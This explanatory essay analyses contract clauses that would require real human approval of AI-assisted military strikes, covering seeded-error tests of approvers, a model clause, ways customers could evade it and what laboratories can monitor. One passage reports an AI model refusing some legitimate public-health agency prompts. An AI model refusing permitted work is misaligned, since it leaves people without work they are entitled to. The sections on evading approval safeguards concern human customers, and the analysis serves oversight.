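The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Suppose an engineer knows that the model confuses schools with barracks but thinks only the officer is responsible for strikes. The officer knows that she will answer for the strike but doesn't know about the confusion. Neither meets the condition, although together they have all the necessary knowledge. Telling the approver about known failures closes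 this gap.

The account has limits as a standard for contracts. Its authors admit that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon is doing what he wants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter reading, on which a system must respond to the reasons people ought to have, not just the reasons they actually have. It also distinguishes immediate reasons from more distant ones. Software that does exactly what the officer clicks follows her immediate intention, but it may still defeat her government's aim of sparing civilians.

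A laboratory and its customer would also disagree about which reasons are "relevant". But the tracking condition suggests testing the approver by changing a fact that ought to matter and seeing whether the decision changes.

### What an approval rate can't show

A customer may offer its approval logs as evidence instead. If 10% of the 240 nominations in the officer's shift are wrong, 24 are wrong and 216 are sound. The table compares four approvers, and its last column gives the average result if somebody also planted 20 errors among their nominations.

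| Approver | Wrong strikes approved | Sound targets lost | Approval rate | Planted errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 24 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | about 22 | about 22 | 90% | 2 |
| Catches half the errors, wrongly rejects 5% of sound proposals | 12 | about 11 | about 90.5% | 10 |
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 90% | 20 |

Three of the four approvers, including the perfect one and the one who never looks, approve about 90% of nominations. A customer that wanted convincing logs could tell its officers to reject every tenth nomination.

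In a war, nobody knows how many of the machine's nominations are wrong, so a 100% approval rate is hard to interpret. It would be damning if a tenth of the nominations were known to be wrong. But if the machine is right 99% of the time, a perfect approver would reject only two or three nominations in a shift of 240, and someone who approves everything would reject none. An inspector couldn't conclude much from that difference, since a shift could easily contain no errors.

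At 99% accuracy, the officer who catches half the errors stops about one wrong strike per shift and wrongly rejects about 12 sound targets. A second officer can re-examine a rejected nomination, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong house, so a commander can't judge from these counts alone whether she does more harm than good. The answer also depends on the targets, because missing a rocket launcher may matter more than missing a supply truck.

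### Planting errors

A seeded-error test gives approvers, without warning, proposals that the tester knows to be wrong and counts how many they reject. If the test plants 20 errors, an approver who catches half of all errors has about a one-in-a-million chance (one half to the 20th power) of missing them all, so bad luck is not a believable excuse for doing so. The test can also identify an approver who rejects one proposal in ten at random. He would catch two planted errors on average, while an approver who catches half of all errors would catch two or fewer only about once in 5,000 tests.

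Twenty errors are too few to distinguish more finely between officers. Someone who catches half of errors on average will usually score from six to 14, so a score of 12 doesn't show that an officer is better than a colleague who scored nine. The tester also has to count the sound nominations an officer rejects, because an officer who rejects everything would score 20 out of 20.

Airports have run tests like this for years. Threat image projection software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, and that the planted images keep screeners in practice and give them feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before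 they return to work.

Screeners at one airport caught 88% of the planted images. This suggests that repetitive checking need not become a formality if people expect errors and get regular feedback. But the score may overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because some of the planted images are easy to recognise as fake. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 images and found that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

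Targeting officers could also learn to spot planted nominations if every one had a slightly odd file number or an obvious playground in the middle of the picture. Testers would have to keep changing their methods. The US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, says in *Covert Testing* that when screening officers consistently discover its tests, the testers start again with harder ones.

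The American programme also shows the risk of letting an organisation test itself. In *Aviation Security*, testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Grover (2016) told senators that nearly 14% of airports had reported no results from planted images in the 2013 fiscal year. The TSA also had local staff send people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. When an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse at most of them, and officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. GAO's 2019 follow-up, also titled *Aviation Security*, found that the TSA had improved its covert testing but still needed to address the vulnerabilities the tests uncovered. A commander whose unit depends on passing has a reason to warn his officers, so someone outside the unit should choose the errors and the dates.

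A missed test at an airport is harmless because the bomb exists only on the screen. In a targeting cell, an officer who misses a planted error has approved an attack on the wrong place, and if the software meant to intercept that approval fails, a weapon may strike a real building. Officers who know that some nominations are fake may also approve a doubtful one because they assume it is a test and nothing will happen. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only where this doesn't harm the operators' performance or affect anyone.

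For lethal decisions, it is safer to plant the errors in a full-shift exercise, like the one that sets review times, on a system with no connection to any weapon. Officers would know it was an exercise, so the results would probably show them at their best, but an officer who misses all 20 errors in an exercise is unlikely to do better in combat. Reviewers could also re-examine a random sample of real approvals afterwards, with enough time to look properly.

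The planted errors should include some that nobody can detect from the file alone. For example, a nomination could include a two-year-old picture of a barracks, while a recent picture, available to any officer who asks for it, shows that the site is now a school. An officer who approves the nomination may have read the file carefully, but she didn't check whether it was still accurate.

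## Can a laboratory write and enforce such a clause?

A laboratory can fit the main requirements of such a clause on half a page. Enforcing them is harder, because the laboratory may be unable to see what an army does with its model on a classified network.

The clause below is this reference's own construction, and no laboratory appears to use it.

> 1. The Customer may attack a target that the Model helped to find, rank, select or engage only if a named human has approved that attack.
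> 2. One approval covers one attack on one target, or on a group in one place if a human identified each member individually.
> 3. An approval counts only if it could have changed the outcome. The approver must have the review time in Annex A, the underlying evidence, a source independent of the Model, and freedom to refuse without penalty.
> 4. An approval lapses at the time limit in Annex A, or earlier if the target or the danger to civilians changes.
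> 5. Annex A, dated 1 January 2027, contains the only exceptions. Later changes to the Customer's rules do not alter Annex A.
> 6. The Customer must prove compliance from its own records. Missing records count as a breach.
> 7. This clause exists to ensure that a human who can stop an attack actually judges whether it is wrongful. Arrangements that defeat that purpose breach this clause.

Annex A would contain whatever varies by type of target, such as minutes of review, expiry times and the evidence each file needs. It would also contain the exception for ships and bases under missile attack. It would be much longer than the clause, and parts of it would probably be classified.

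The annex is dated because what a contract means by "the law" can change when the law changes. Howard and Versweyveld cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes" and the Supreme Court held that this included statutes passed later. A contract can include a "freezing clause", under which only the law at signing applies, but Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government. The model clause avoids the problem because it contains the full text of the standard instead of citing a directive. If the Pentagon rewrites Directive 3000.09, the annex stays the same. Congress could still override the annex, and the laboratory might get no compensation.

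The wording of the prohibition needs care too. Google's contract reportedly says its system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted by The Decoder, thinks ignoring this phrase wouldn't breach the contract. OpenAI's surveillance clause forbids only what the customer does "intentionally". The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warns that this qualifier could make compliance depend on how the customer describes a use. The model clause uses "only if" and doesn't mention intention.

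### Five ways around it

A customer can't avoid the clause by defining "autonomous" narrowly, because the clause doesn't use the word. It could still argue that the model didn't "help", for example because the model only summarised intercepted calls and an analyst picked the house from the summary. "Helped" is broad enough to cover this, but it may be too broad. If an officer uses the model to translate one document that mentions a bridge, an attack on the bridge arguably needs the full procedure. Annex A would have to list minor uses that don't count, and the customer would push for a long list.

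Customers also can't satisfy the clause by moving the human decision earlier, at least for ordinary strikes. An order to attack "rocket launchers in this valley until Friday" doesn't approve any particular attack, so it doesn't satisfy paragraph 1. The missile-defence exception still allows earlier decisions, so customers will try to make it cover other uses.

Paragraph 2 stops an officer from approving two hundred scattered buildings with one signature. How it applies to groups is somewhat open to dispute, because "one place" could mean a stretch of road or an entire district.

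The clause makes it harder to get around the threshold with a powerless approver, without fully preventing it. The customer has to give the approver time, evidence and the freedom to refuse, but she may still click "approve" without using any of them. Her approval could have changed the outcome, so it satisfies paragraph 3. Although it defeats the purpose in paragraph 7, the laboratory would struggle to prove that she wasn't paying attention. Pressure can also be hard to detect, for example if a commander never punishes a refusal but doesn't promote officers who refuse.

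The customer can't change the standard alone, which closes the fifth route as long as the laboratory refuses to loosen it. But the customer can press the laboratory to sign a looser annex, and the clause offers no protection if the laboratory agrees. The Pentagon's January 2026 memo gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

A dishonest customer could also forge its records. But if the customer bears the burden of proof, someone there has to invent a review, which is riskier than keeping no record of one.

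### Why the clause needs both rules and a purpose

"One approval covers one attack on one target" is close to a bright-line rule, while "could have changed the outcome" is an open standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow wrote in 1992 that rules and standards differ mainly in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit, while a court decides much of what a standard requires afterwards, as with "drive at a reasonable speed".

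A bright-line rule encourages people to design arrangements that only just comply with it. The standard example is an American tax case. To pay less tax on some shares, Evelyn Gregory set up a company in 1928 that existed for a few days. Each step matched the wording of the law on corporate reorganisations, but the Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the company had no business purpose and the arrangement wasn't what the law meant by a reorganisation. The scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan call this "creative compliance". An approver who opens ten nominations at once, so that their minimum review times run together, is doing much the same.

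An open standard has the opposite weakness, because the party it restrains interprets it first. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the US delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An officer who sincerely trusts the software and approves its nominations in four seconds might meet that standard. Similarly, according to The Decoder, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, argues that "appropriate human oversight" in Google's contract doesn't necessarily put a person between identifying a target and the order to fire.

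Using both the rules and a stated purpose helps because they fail in different situations. The rules give an officer something she can follow at three in the morning and an auditor something to count. The stated purpose covers tricks the drafters did not foresee. Suppose the customer uses its own small program to reshuffle the model's ranked list, then claims that the program did the ranking. The laboratory would answer that the model still "helped", but if a lawyer found a way around that word, paragraph 7 would apply. The stated purpose also helps interpret "one place". Calling a district one place defeats the purpose if no single person could have judged its forty buildings together.

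A purpose clause also gives the laboratory room to invent restrictions that the customer never accepted. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned the D.C. Circuit of a "very real prospect of new red lines". That is a fair worry about any supplier, and British tax law suggests a way to limit the risk. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it. A weapons contract could set a similarly high bar for paragraph 7 and refer disputes to a security-cleared panel appointed by both sides.

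### What the laboratory can see

Anthropic could see almost nothing of how the Pentagon used Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling in Anthropic's favor, calls the usage policy for that work "a purely contractual limit". The national-security version, Claude Gov, recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the US military had used his company's tools in the strike on the Iranian school, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

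OpenAI claims that its cloud-only deployment and safety software let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Tillipman considers this potentially the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because software, unlike a contract, can block a forbidden use before it happens. But if the software blocks a lawful use, the published text doesn't settle whether OpenAI's discretion or the Pentagon's right to use the system for "all lawful purposes" prevails.

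Such software could still miss token approval, because it might process a request to rank 240 objects but have no record of the officer who approves them four seconds apart on another system. A laboratory could ask for the approval screen to run in the laboratory's cloud as well. The software could then release nominations only as fast as the registered approvers have time to review them, so the cap would no longer depend on the customer's discipline. But a customer could register people who don't exist, or copy the nominations to a second screen, so somebody would still have to inspect the targeting cell.

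### Logs, auditors, engineers and refusals

Under paragraph 6, the customer would record what each approver saw, how long she saw it, and what she decided. The laboratory needn't read these records, which an army has good reason not to share with a company. A cleared auditor could draw a random sample and report only whether the sample complied with the annex.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the US government could write rules for its own monitoring and auditing whenever it removes a model's built-in guarantees. Internal auditors would have the access they need, but they may also have a reason to be lenient. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that self-verification isn't enough for military systems and that several parties should take part in verification. The paper is about checks between countries, but its argument applies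 at least as well to a customer auditing its own approvals.

Engineers on site might notice things the logs don't record. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages. An amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run US operations. An engineer there could see officers clearing a queue without opening the files. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't tell whether the engineers may report what they see. The Intercept found no such section in the released Google and xAI papers, though it was still waiting for the contracts for those companies' classified work.

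An engineer whose job is to make the system useful to a command would be poorly placed to inspect that command. Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

Refusals trained into a model work even where the laboratory can't monitor the model's use. For example, Claude could refuse to rank people for attack. But a model can't verify whether an officer will read its answer. Even if it required an approver's name and the time of her review, the customer could make them up.

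Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC accused Anthropic of malice or even carelessness. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless counted restrictions trained into Claude as support for treating the company as a supply-chain risk.

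The Pentagon has tried to reduce refusals in other ways. Its January memo directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that required OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract but later withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon now says no active OpenAI contract contains the phrase.

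The laboratory has some leverage because changing a model's refusals takes expertise. Reuters reported during the dispute that the Pentagon would probably have needed Anthropic's own staff to retool Claude. Google has reportedly given up much of that leverage by agreeing to help modify its safety settings on request.

### After a breach

Suppose an auditor finds that officers in one targeting cell approved strikes in seconds. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and, if it wins, usually gets money. Money is a poor remedy here because the people the strikes harmed aren't parties to the contract and the laboratory may have lost nothing.

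The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were "other transactions", a more flexible form that falls outside the main procurement rules. The parties can write their own procedure for disputes, though they may overlook it. A laboratory could ask for graded remedies. For example, the customer might have ten days to produce the missing records. If it failed, the laboratory could suspend target nominations for that cell while translation and logistics continued. On a network that the laboratory can't reach, the customer would have to carry out the suspension itself.

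Termination is much cruder, comes after the strikes, and may not even be available. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until there was a replacement. Draft US procurement rules quoted by Tech Policy Press would go further by requiring suppliers to grant an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful government purpose.

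A laboratory can still decline to supply its next model. AI improves so quickly that an army limited to last year's version would soon notice the disadvantage. But withholding the model takes months to have an effect and penalizes every user in the department, including those who followed the clause.

### When a contractor stands in between

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, who agreed to the usage policy. A clause in such an agreement binds the partner, which doesn't approve strikes, and the army may have agreed to different terms. As Tillipman notes, the rights and restrictions can be spread over several contracts, so the laboratory's own agreement with the government may not determine how soldiers use the model.

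The laboratory would therefore have to require the contractor to include the whole clause, and audit rights for the laboratory, in its contract with the army. The contractor also designs the approval screen. If it puts the evidence behind three menus, officers will rarely open it, however good the laboratory's model is. When several companies' models contribute to one nomination, each supplier can assume another is checking the approvals. The contract should make one named party responsible for the whole approval process.

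Even asking questions is risky without an agreed procedure. An Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about a military operation became one of the Pentagon's reasons for distrusting the company, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic didn't object to the use. Under Secretary Michael also accused the company of wanting an "approval role" in operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he later explained that he was referring to a meeting where Anthropic suggested that the department could call in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander can't sensibly plan around a phone call to a supplier. It is better for the parties to agree on every exception beforehand, in the annex, and to leave questions about past operations to scheduled audits.

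### Who should set the rules?

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Some of the Pentagon's critics also dislike companies setting military rules. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying that private corporations make decisions in warfare that are the obligations of states. Varella cites five scholars who argue that companies cannot be the last line of defence against unreasonable government demands.

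Contracts are also a poor substitute for public law. They bind only the parties that sign them, and much of their text is secret. OpenAI's amendment on surveillance followed a public backlash, and Altman announced it by posting an internal memo on social media. A legislature would at least have to debate such a change and vote on it.

Suppliers routinely restrict what the government may do with their products. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman points out that when an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the seller's usual terms are the starting point. The government can ask for broader rights, and the seller can refuse or charge more. Anthropic, in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and the California court both accept that the department is also free to choose another supplier.

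A laboratory also knows things about its model that the customer doesn't, and it can set limits on that basis without trying to run the customer's operations. Amodei told the Pentagon in a January email that his proposed limits came "from our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failures, and that he wasn't second-guessing the department's expertise in operations.

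That argument supports some parts of the model clause better than others. A laboratory may know how often its model mistakes a school for a barracks, so it can reasonably insist that the approver have the evidence to catch the mistake. It knows much less about how a targeting cell works, or how long a launcher stays in one place. The review times in the annex should therefore come from joint tests with experienced officers. If a legislature set sound rules for human approval, a laboratory would have much less reason to write its own, though it could still turn down the work.

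The Conversation's *Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute*, by the information systems professor Emmanuelle Vaast, recommends that public procurement standards name prohibited uses and call for audits and independent oversight. Canada or a European country could adopt such standards for its own military without waiting for the US government to act.

### Will the customer simply go elsewhere?

Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Other suppliers quickly replaced Anthropic. After eight companies signed agreements for classified networks, The Decoder presumed that the other seven had accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI work, wanted several suppliers so the department wouldn't rely on one, according to Tom's Hardware.

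A customer could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The licence may forbid use in weapons, but the developer can't read the prompts or cut off access, and probably doesn't know who is using the model. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the websites that distribute such models don't systematically control how people use them afterwards. There seems to be no public example of an army choosing an open-weight model because a laboratory's terms were too strict, though an army would have little reason to announce it.

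This objection is serious because the replacement model may make more mistakes, and its supplier may not require a human check. A strict clause could then lead to more wrongful strikes than a loose one. But a laboratory that can't see how the customer uses its model wasn't protecting many people by staying. Switching is also slow. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and a customer that expects such a delay may prefer to negotiate.

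The objection also applies more to bans than to the model clause, which doesn't prohibit any mission or lawful target. An army that already reviews its strikes carefully would have to keep better records, accept an auditor and let some fleeting targets go. It might still leave, perhaps because it doesn't want auditors near its secrets.

Customers would gain less by leaving if several laboratories used the same annex. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every laboratory, and the department planned a working group with AI companies and cloud providers, which could discuss such an annex. Competitors that jointly refuse to sell on other terms may violate antitrust law, so it would be safer for a government or standards body to write the annex. It would still not restrict an army's use of an open-weight model it has already downloaded.
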